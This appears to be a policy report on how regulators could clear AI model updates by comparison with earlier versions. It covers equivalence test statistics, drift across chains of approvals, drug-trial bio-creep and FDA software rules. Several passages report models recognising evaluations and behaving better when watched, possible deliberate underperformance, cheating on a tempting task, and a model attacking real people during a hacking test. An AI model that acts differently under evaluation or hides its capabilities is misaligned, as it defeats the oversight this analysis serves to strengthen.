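*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied the two-sided method to several language-model setups, using 635 items and a margin of 5 points. GPT-5.3-chat with some added components passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best GPT-4.1 setup would have needed a margin of 12 points. Equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 held only at a margin of 7 points, so the researchers reported near-parity instead of a match. A less careful team could have chosen 7 points after seeing the results and claimed equivalence, so a regulator has to fix the margin in advance.

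Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. In regulation, that would give the most lenient margin to the developer with the smallest test. A better basis is the reference model's full assessment. For example, if attacks succeed against the reference model 10 percent of the time, and assessors concluded that the risk would still be acceptable at 15 percent, a margin of two points is defensible. It would not be defensible if they had concluded that 10 percent was already the limit.

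### Which direction each test should take

Most of the tests for clearance by comparison should be one-sided, and the direction depends on the property:

| Property | What the developer must rule out | What it need not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, such as success at steps of a cyberattack | A rise of m or more | A fall |
| Harmful propensity, such as deceiving users | A rise of m or more | A fall |
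| Safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests blocked | A fall of m or more | A rise |
| Useful performance, such as skill at programming | Nothing | A rise or a fall |

The benchmark condition in the EU's Code of Practice resembles the first row, but without a figure for m.

Each property needs its own test and margin. If a regulator averaged the results into one safety score, better refusals could offset a gain in hacking ability. Useful performance can be allowed to improve without limit only because the dangerous-capability tests are meant to catch any skill that also helps an attacker.

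A two-sided test still makes sense when a developer claims that nothing has changed, for example after compressing a model to save memory. Assessors should also look into a large, unexplained fall in a dangerous-capability score, because the model may have underperformed deliberately or the test equipment may have been faulty.

Requiring a version to pass every test keeps the risk of a wrong clearance low, but harmless versions will often fail. If an unchanged version has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing all of them. A regulator would need larger tests, and also rules on retesting, because developers would be tempted to rerun failed tests until the version passed.

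### How many test items are needed?

Suppose two versions each fail 10 percent of test items, where a failure might be complying with a harmful request. The margin is two percentage points and each one-sided test is at the 5 percent level. The developer wants 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of passing if the versions really are equal. For percentages, Lakens's formula gives the number of items per version, n, as:

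n = 2p(1 − p) × (a + b)² ÷ m²

Here p is the failure rate and m is the margin. The number a comes from the normal curve and is 1.645 for a 5 percent error rate. The number b reflects the power. A 90 percent chance of passing leaves a 10 percent chance of failing, which the formula splits equally between the two tests, so b is also 1.645. The calculation is then:

n = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,870

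The developer therefore needs about 4,900 independent items for each version. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple that number. A one-sided non-inferiority test needs about 3,850 items per version, because there is just one test to fail and b drops to 1.282. A developer that wanted a 90 percent chance of passing all of 20 such tests would need about 8,000 items per version for each test.

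These figures assume that the two versions are exactly equal. If the new version's true failure rate is 9 percent, about 1,600 items are enough for the one-sided test. If it is 11 percent, which is still within the margin, the developer needs about 16,000. A developer that improves its safeguards therefore needs fewer items to prove its case. *Through the looking glass*, an explanation of non-inferiority trials in medicine, makes the same point about a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one.

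Developers normally give both versions the same test, which reduces the number of items needed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the items on which the versions disagree help to show whether one is worse. In the formula, the share of these items replaces 2p(1 − p). In this example, two versions with unrelated failures would disagree on 18 percent of items, so the test would still need 4,870 items. If they disagree on only 5 percent, about 1,350 are enough.

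Kübler and colleagues used paired results to check whether changes that make models cheaper to run also harm them, and could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 percent. They recommend removing items on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, which let them cut one large benchmark almost in half. This is sensible for routine compression, but in a safety comparison it could remove the items that an unfamiliar kind of change would affect.

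Singh measured disagreement in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median of 12 percent. At that level of disagreement, Singh calculates that a test with a margin of two points and 80 percent power needs 1,855 items. That is correct for a one-sided test. But a two-sided test consists of two one-sided tests, and Singh's formula doesn't split the chance of failure between them. A two-sided test with 1,855 items would therefore pass an unchanged model only about 60 percent of the time. Many published evaluations were too small even by Singh's standard. In roughly 70 percent of the comparisons, the data could establish neither equivalence nor a difference.

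**Items that resemble each other.** Ten rewordings of one harmful request don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* corrects for this by multiplying the number of items by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the example would need about 18,000 items instead of 4,870.

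**Rare failures.** A margin of two points is far too loose for a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts, because it would allow the rate to rise 21-fold. The margin has to shrink with the failure rate. If it stays at one-fifth of that rate, as in the example, the number of items rises steeply:

| Failure rate | Margin | Independent items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 4,900 |
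| 1% | 0.2 points | 54,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 540,000 |

A developer could run half a million short automated prompts, but not half a million long tasks or trials with human participants. Ordinary sampling can seldom show equivalence for rare and severe failures, so assessors would have to search for them deliberately, for example by attacking both versions with the same methods and effort.

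### Measuring the overall change

A regulator may also want to know how much a model has changed overall. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two kinds of measure in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They leave the thresholds to policymakers.

The measure they prefer compares capability profiles. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, build the profile from four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's level in each domain depends on how often it succeeds at each grade of difficulty. If the old version's levels are A₁ to A₄ and the new version's are B₁ to B₄, there are two simple ways to measure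 the distance:

L1 = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

L∞ (L-infinity) = the largest of those four differences

Suppose the old version is at level 3 in each of four domains. One update raises every domain to 3.2, and another raises only reasoning, to 3.8. L1 (the sum of the changes) is 0.8 for both updates, but L∞ (the largest change) is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor L1 because it counts every change and because successive changes in the same direction add up. For safety, L∞ seems at least as important, since one large jump may be more dangerous than four small ones.

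Both distances ignore direction, so a loss of skill counts as much as a gain. The four domains are also so broad that a version with much better knowledge of how to grow viruses might have almost the same profile as its predecessor. A regulator could apply the same formulas to a profile of dangerous capabilities and propensities, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities in future work.

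Their alternative compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses chance-adjusted probability agreement (CAPA), which Shashwat Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one question, multiply the probabilities that the two versions give to each option, then add up the results. The measure uses the average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would reach:

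Chance agreement = s₁s₂ + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) × the average of 1 ÷ (k − 1)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the average probabilities that the versions give to the correct answer, and k is the number of options per question. A score of 1 means both versions are always certain of the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. A model that is often uncertain scores below 1 even against itself, so testers should compare the reference model with itself before interpreting the result.

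The two kinds of measure can give different results. Suppose both versions take a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the old version gets 800 right, and each version assigns all its probability to one answer on every question.

| | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | It gets 100 questions wrong that the old version got right, and 100 right that the old version got wrong, with the same totals at each level of difficulty | It solves ten questions at a level where the old version solved none |
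| Questions right | 800 | 810 |
| Capability profile | No change | Rises |
| Questions with the same answer | 800 | 990 |
| CAPA | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Suppose version A has the same capability profile as the previous model but answers a fifth of the questions differently, while version B gives almost all the same answers but can now do something harder. Assessors worried about new capabilities would care more about B, but someone whose product depends on particular answers would care more about A.

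Singh found many real cases like version A. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145 it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a third of the results changed.

### Do the versions produce the same outputs?

Multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what a model writes. A more general approach is to collect many answers from both versions to the same prompts and test whether they could have come from the same model. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in 2024. It measures how much more similar answers are when they come from the same source than when they come from different sources, then shuffles the source labels many times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance.

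"Model Equivalence Testing" examined 31 services that host Meta's Llama models for paying customers and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. In 2025, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues reported a more sensitive method, which tracks the probabilities a model gives to a single word or word fragment. It could detect one step of fine-tuning.

That sensitivity makes these tests poorly suited to assessing safety. Nearly any deliberate update would fail, including one that only fixed spelling. Kübler and colleagues point out that even an unchanged model can give different answers on different hardware. A pass is also hard to interpret because, as with any ordinary significance test, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the versions are the same. A tester could set a margin for the distance between the two distributions, but nobody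 knows what distance corresponds to an acceptable increase in harm.

The tests are much better suited to checking whether two models are the same. A regulator could use them to confirm that the model the public is using is the one assessors examined, or that a developer has restored an earlier version. They would also reveal an unannounced change if the regulator had stored enough answers from the approved version.

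### Comparing the versions' internals

Researchers can also look for differences inside the two networks, as OpenAI did when it found the feature linked to emergent misalignment. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for two models and shows which features are active in only one model. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found that the usual way of training crosscoders labeled many features as new when both models had them, and they found another method that largely avoided this error.

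A simpler method is to run both versions on the same ordinary text and subtract one's internal activity from the other's. Minder and colleagues showed later that year that this difference often reveals what a fine-tuned model was trained on, even when the text is unrelated to that subject. When they amplified the difference and added it back into the model, the model produced passages resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to this information identified the subject of the training far better than agents that could only question the model.

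The method worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters that had been trained to believe false facts or had emergent misalignment. But these models had been trained on very narrow data. When the researchers mixed in ordinary text, as a developer might in a real update, the traces largely disappeared.

Developers have started to compare model internals across product versions. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic used readings of its models' internal states to check whether the models treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The share of audit transcripts with this pattern was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

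Comparing the internals of two model versions is most useful for deciding what else to test. For example, if a feature linked to deception is more active in the new version, assessors can test further for deception. If the comparison finds no difference, the assessors' tools may be unable to represent what changed.

### When a test makes different versions look alike

No margin can protect against a behavior that nobody measures, such as sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

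Saturated benchmarks are also misleading. If both versions solve nearly every item, they rarely disagree, and the paired formula then requires very few items, so the least informative tests are the easiest to pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A regulator should give little weight to equivalence on a test that the reference model almost always passes or almost always fails.

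Weak elicitation has a similar effect. If testers don't draw out each version's full ability with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts, both versions get low scores and appear equally harmless. Scoring can matter just as much. When Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's output, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

A scientist who hopes to find a difference has good reason to avoid such mistakes, but many of them help a developer that wants to show equivalence. One remedy is to include a version that should fail. For example, the developer could train a copy of the reference model to be slightly more harmful, then show that its tests detect the change. The comparison of language-model setups had a check of this kind, because GPT-4.1 failed the equivalence test on the same 635 items on which another setup passed.

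### Models that recognize tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption has become much weaker. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

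A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96 percent figure does not show how much the suspicion affected its behavior. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card also gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of testing changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

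| Version | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version appears to have improved by 46 points with the line and by 23 points without it. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows why test recognition is especially harmful to comparisons. If both versions behaved better in tests to the same degree, the error would partly cancel out, but when only the newer one does, it looks safer than it is.

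Experts can disagree about why a newer model behaves better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better afterward. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

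Bad behavior is informative even if a model believes the situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The AISI researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. Good behavior by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

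A regulator could also compare how much each version's behavior changes when it sees signs of a test. The developer would run both versions with and without those signs, and show that the improvement they cause in the new version is no more than a set margin above their effect on the old one. This needs about twice as many runs in each condition as a simple comparison with the same margin, because it measures a difference between two differences. It also requires some tasks that the model can't distinguish from real use, which are becoming harder to build. Tasks based on records of actual use would probably work best.

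Reading a model's reasoning will not reliably show whether it has recognized a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that the same AISI research found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also recognize a test without writing that down.

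## How far can a model drift through a series of small approved changes?

An equivalence test compares only two versions. If a regulator clears one version after another this way, losses that were each too small to matter can add up, as they did in the predicate creep of medical devices. How large the total loss can get depends mainly on which earlier version each new one has to match.

### The limit on total drift

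Suppose a fully assessed model complies with 10 percent of harmful requests, and the regulator lets each new version exceed its reference model's rate by up to two percentage points. Under rolling comparison, the reference is the version approved just before, so the rate can reach 12 percent in the first new version, 14 percent in the second and 30 percent in the tenth. Under a fixed anchor, the reference is always the last fully assessed model, so the limit stays at 12 percent.

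Let f₀ be the first model's failure rate, fₖ the rate after k updates, and m the margin:

Rolling comparison: fₖ ≤ f₀ + k × m

Fixed anchor: fₖ ≤ f₀ + m

The rolling limit comes from applying the same rule k times, so f₁ can be at most f₀ + m, f₂ at most f₁ + m, and so on.

Drift can be faster still if the regulator sets the margin as a share of the current reference model's failure rate. With a margin of one-fifth, ten updates could multiply the rate by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, taking it from 10 to 62 percent. Some medical trials use much looser margins. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or implantable valves from different manufacturers often used margins that allowed more than 1.5 times the comparator's risk. Three generations at 1.5 times could more than triple the risk.

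These are worst cases, because a developer has to show that the loss is smaller than the margin. A version truly two points worse has only a 5 percent chance of passing a test at the 5 percent level. But a version one point worse would pass about 40 percent of the time with 3,850 test items per version, and about 90 percent with 16,000. Larger tests therefore let a rolling chain lose a point at nearly every step, because they are better at confirming that each loss is within the margin. With a fixed anchor, a second one-point loss would put the new version right at the margin, where it would probably fail.

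### Errors from repeated testing

Even a good test sometimes clears a version it should reject, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of tests. If a developer submits 20 versions that are each worse than the reference model by exactly the margin, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. This can happen even with a fixed anchor, but rolling comparison makes it more harmful because the wrongly cleared version becomes the standard for the next one.

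The figure is too pessimistic for a developer whose versions are mostly as good as the reference model, but it is more realistic for one that keeps adjusting and resubmitting a poor version until it passes.

A regulator can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 20 tests, it could run each one at the 0.25 percent level, which would raise the number of items needed per version from about 3,850 to 7,500. That is practical for short automated prompts. But a regulator doesn't know how many versions a developer will submit, and if it spreads the same 5 percent over an unlimited series, the later tests become almost impossible to pass.

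### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. When an effective drug for a serious disease already exists, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers run a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. If drug B is slightly worse than A, and C is slightly worse than B, a later drug could pass its trial and still be no better than a placebo.

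Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an existing drug. A new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's benefit. In most of the simulations, the new drug became the comparator for the next trial only if it also appeared better than the current comparator, a stricter rule than always comparing against the most recently approved drug.

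Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Even in the worst setting, a drug with little or no benefit won approval in 6 percent of chains. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95 to 45 percent over the chain, that share rose to as much as 16 percent, and larger trials only partly helped.

In one setting with this falling share of patients, no ineffective drug won approval when the quality of new drugs stayed around a fixed level. When new drugs were typically a little weaker than the current standard, an ineffective one won approval in 23 percent of chains. The second case is more relevant to AI because developers often build a new version from the last one, so a loss in one version is likely to carry over to the next.

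The chains that went wrong also tended to start with an overestimate of the first drug's benefit. An AI chain could start with the same kind of error if the first model recognized its full assessment as a test and behaved better than usual. Accurate comparisons later in the chain would not correct that error.

Poorly run trials add to the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting the new one can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, because the two groups become more alike. Something similar could happen in an AI test if a shared filter answered some requests for both versions.

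The evidence that bio-creep has happened with real drugs is weak. *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined 18 drugs that FDA had approved on the basis of such trials and reported no sign of bio-creep, although most of the margins were between 5 and 20 percent. FDA had checked that each drug would beat a placebo, and its officials said that later trials would most likely use the same comparator unless the newer drug proved superior. The drug record is therefore mostly evidence about a system that kept returning to its original standard, and is little help in predicting what happens when each new product can always be compared with the one approved just before it.

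Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials. They found that the new treatments did better than the old ones on average, and concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average". Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. They calculated that if 69 percent of the treatments entering such trials were worse than the existing ones, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56 percent chance of being worse. The margins may therefore have done little to prevent a decline, and patients were protected mainly because most of the new treatments were good.

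### Simulated updates to medical AI

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea to software that its maker can update easily and often. They simulated a diagnostic program and measured its accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears.

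At each point in time, the manufacturer proposed a new model. An acceptable update could be up to 0.05 worse than its reference on either measure, but had to be better on at least one. The researchers compared several approval policies:

- **Last approved model:** the new model has to be acceptable compared with the one now in use. This is rolling comparison.
- **First model:** the new model has to be acceptable compared with the original. This is a fixed anchor.
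- **All approved models:** the new model has to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far, and the policy has a limited error budget.
- **All approved models, with rewards:** the policy works the same way, but earns more error budget when a model proves clearly better than earlier ones.

The third policy capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each new set of tests used part of this error budget, and that part became available again once the tests had left the window. The tests for each proposed model ran from the oldest approved model to the newest and stopped at the first failure.

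In one scenario, each proposed model was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. Every step was within the margin, but after a few steps the model was worse on both measures. This could happen without bad faith if a manufacturer were trying to make its product simpler or cheaper, as AI developers often do.

In another scenario, the proposed models improved for the first 15 time points, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten. The researchers ran each scenario 50 times, over 200 time points for the steady decline and 100 for the rise and fall. These were the average final sensitivities:

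| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all approved models | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Compare with all approved models, with rewards | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Under steady decline, rolling comparison approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell by 0.073, more than the 0.05 margin for any one step. The drop was still far below the theoretical limit of 0.45 (9 × 0.05) because each step was smaller than the margin and improved one of the measures. The other policies approved only about one update, and sensitivity fell by about 0.01.

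### Why an old anchor can be too lenient

The rise-and-fall scenario shows the weakness of a fixed anchor. Models proposed early in the series were much better than the original, which had a sensitivity of 0.697. Later models that had lost most of this improvement were still better than the original, so they were approved. Under this policy, about 42 updates were approved and the final sensitivity was 0.749, a loss of about half of the gain that the other policies kept.

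A fixed anchor limits how far a model can fall below its first version, but later improvements can still be lost. Suppose a developer's first model blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and a later version blocks 98 percent. With a margin of two points from the fixed anchor, a new version that blocks only 88 percent would still pass. If new versions were compared with every approved version, they would have to block at least 96 percent.

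The anchor's age matters less for dangerous capabilities. These usually increase from one version to the next, so new versions move further from an old anchor until the developer has to do a new full assessment. An old anchor makes the comparison stricter for properties that tend to get worse, but it also allows a new version to lose later improvements and still pass.

Rolling comparison did well in this scenario, probably because an update had to be better than a recent approved model on at least one of the two measures. When the proposed models were getting worse on both, none could pass. Clearance by comparison as usually proposed for AI would lack this protection, because it would only require a new version to be no more than slightly worse.

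Comparing with every approved model did well in both scenarios, but it delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that made large improvements at every step, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.80. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 under the error-controlled policy without rewards, 0.771 under rolling comparison and 0.790 when every update was approved automatically. If safety fixes arrive that quickly, a strict approval policy does some harm by delaying them.

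### What the simulations assume

The simulated regulator had only two measures of accuracy to check, and it could eventually learn whether each diagnosis was right. A regulator of AI models would have many more properties to check, and often there would be no agreed correct answer.

The error guarantees also require new data for each round of testing. An AI developer that reused the same prompts could gradually tune its models to them, and scores would improve without any change in how the models perform in ordinary use.

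The hardest assumption to meet is that the population is stable, so that a model that is better today will also be better next month. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the ranking of models keeps changing. Their policy of comparing each new model with all approved models ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while leaving the original model in place would have given 0.773. Averaged over the whole period, the policy still did worse than making no updates, though by much less (0.687 against 0.712). The use of general-purpose models also changes constantly, as people find new tasks for them and attackers find new ways around their safeguards. A new version might therefore resist this year's attacks less well than its predecessor, even if it resisted last year's better.

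The researchers also concluded that no automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. Two years would probably be too long for AI models, which change much faster than most diagnostic software.

A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), developed a method for changing populations. The method uses incoming data to adjust how readily it approves updates, and approves them less readily when performance drops are common. The deployed model can also decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost, such as that of having a doctor examine the case. If the population changes gradually enough, the average risk never exceeds that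 cost plus a set margin.

A limit on average risk makes sense for a program that reads thousands of similar scans, but it protects much less against a single catastrophic failure. The method also needs prompt, correct feedback on every case in its monitoring data, but a developer rarely learns what a user did with a model's answer.

### When distances add up

The Feng simulations tracked two measures, but a regulator may also want a single figure for how far a model has moved. The L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in a model's capability levels, is the natural choice for a series of updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the L1 distances of successive updates add up exactly if the updates affect different capabilities, or if updates that affect the same capability move it in the same direction.

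Suppose a model's reasoning level rises from 3.0 to 3.2 and then to 3.5, while its other levels stay the same. The steps of 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.5, which is also the distance from the first version to the last. If the level instead rises from 3.0 to 3.4 and then falls back to 3.0, the steps add up to 0.8, but the distance from the first version to the last is zero.

L∞, the largest single change, doesn't generally add up in this way. If one update raises reasoning by 0.4 and the next raises attention by 0.4, the two steps total 0.8, but the largest difference between the first and last versions is only 0.4. A regulator using only L∞ could miss a model that was slowly changing in every respect.

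The sum of the distances between successive versions is never smaller than the direct distance between the first and last, so it can serve as an upper limit on total drift when the first version is no longer available for testing. But measurement errors add up in this sum instead of canceling out, because distances are never negative. If retesting an unchanged model typically gives a distance of 0.2, ten updates that changed nothing would add up to 2.0. A direct comparison of the first and last versions would give about 0.2, so it is the better measure when both versions are available.

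The direction of successive changes matters as much as their size. If each of 16 updates raises a failure rate by half a point, the total increase is eight points. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it by half a point, the typical total change is about two points, because it grows with the square root of the number of updates. Real updates could follow either pattern, or almost cancel each other out.

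### What studies of language models have measured

The best-known early evidence, now mostly of historical interest, comes from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions more than once, and its answers disagreed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in the other, according to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Any measure of drift has to allow for that background variation.

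More recent studies have found that models can change without a new name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed, Kaplan reports. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found changes between June and August even though the researchers had requested a fixed version of a model. One component of the model's bias had halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. In June the model used extended reasoning in 59 percent of runs, but when the researchers later tried to recreate the setup, it used extended reasoning in every run.

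When a hosting company changes how it runs a model, the change affects fixed anchors as well as users, because the reference model can behave differently even if its weights stay the same. A developer would have to preserve the software and settings along with the weights. Otherwise, a later comparison could measure changes in the reference model as well as in the new version.

Updates that improve a model overall also make it worse at some things. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 that the old versions had solved. On a larger set, they failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 that the old versions had solved. Sheng and Lu found no signal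 that reliably predicted such failures for every task and update, so a developer can't safely test only the answers that seem likely to change.

Comparing only the first and last versions in a series can miss changes in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. For the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. The widening appeared when the researchers took 50 samples per problem, but not when they took one. Comparing the newest version with a fixed anchor would have assessed that version fairly, but people had also used the worse version in between.

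Other behavior has stayed fairly stable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance differed less between generations of a model family than between families. On a test about toxic language, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 6.62 percent in Llama-2-7B to 8.61 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12 percent. Unnecessary refusals stayed low in the Qwen models, which became slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests. This is good evidence that safety behavior does not steadily erode with each generation, though it covers small open models and fairly simple tests.

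None of these studies shows how often successive updates to a frontier product push the same behavior in the same direction. Until someone measures this over a long series of updates, a regulator can't tell whether total drift usually comes close to the rolling limit or stays far below it.

Kaplan offers a way to make such measurements more reliable. The method first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then tests copies that have been changed by known amounts. With a modest number of questions, it can detect shifts of a few percentage points. If the smallest shift it could detect were three points and each update made a model one point worse, comparing each version only with its predecessor would never detect the decline, but comparing each with a fixed earlier version would reveal it within a few updates.

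Whether drift is detected also depends on which score is used. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, while the overall score didn't change.

In the main experiment, drift could go undetected even when measured against a fixed anchor. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, their behavior looked the same as that of a copy trained only on correct advice until three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. The change became visible at 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same copies behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

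These were separate copies of a small model, not a chain of product updates. But if a series of updates had the same effect, each could pass a comparison with reasoning switched on until a late update, when the accumulated change would suddenly appear. A developer that also tested with reasoning switched off would see the change building up.

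## How do other safety regulators decide that a change needs a new review?

How far a product can drift depends on which changes a regulator reviews and which earlier version it compares the changed product with. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants have all had to write rules on this because they could not review every change.

### Software changes to medical devices

The manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse, or that makes a major change to its intended use. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software.

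The manufacturer first considers why it is making the change. If it intends to improve patients' outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k), whatever the rest of the analysis finds. This rule would be awkward for AI models because the most valuable safety repairs would have to wait for review.

The manufacturer then works through the questions below until an answer determines whether the change needs a new review. The last column gives rough AI counterparts, which do not come from the FDA.

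| Question | If yes | Device example | Similar change to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | No new 510(k) | Patching a security hole | Protecting the weights better against theft |
| 2. Does it only restore the specification FDA last cleared? | No new 510(k) | Stopping software from cutting short the number on a specimen's barcode | Restoring an approved system prompt after an accidental edit |
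| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing controls don't cover? | New 510(k) | Adding a measure of brain activity that could cause a misdiagnosis if the monitor calculated it wrongly | Adding a tool that operates other software |
| 3b. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) | Letting a surgical robot's instrument move further before a fault stops it | Loosening a filter for requests about weapons |
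| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | New 510(k) | Changing a laboratory test in a way that could alter doctors' decisions | Greatly changing the model's skill at its main tasks |

If no question leads to a new 510(k), the manufacturer records its reasoning, keeps it on file and makes the change.

In the robot example, the manufacturer wants fewer false alarms and has found in its own analysis that the wider limit is still safe. FDA would require a new 510(k) anyway, because the company has altered a control that prevents serious injury. An AI developer is in the same position when it wants to relax a filter's threshold because the filter blocks too many legitimate requests.

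FDA also warns that software failures tend to be systematic, so manufacturers can't estimate their probability with the usual statistical methods. When a manufacturer can't estimate how likely a harm is, FDA says it should judge the risk by severity alone. A regulator that applied this rule to frontier models would have to review almost any change that might newly help someone make a biological weapon, however unlikely that seemed.

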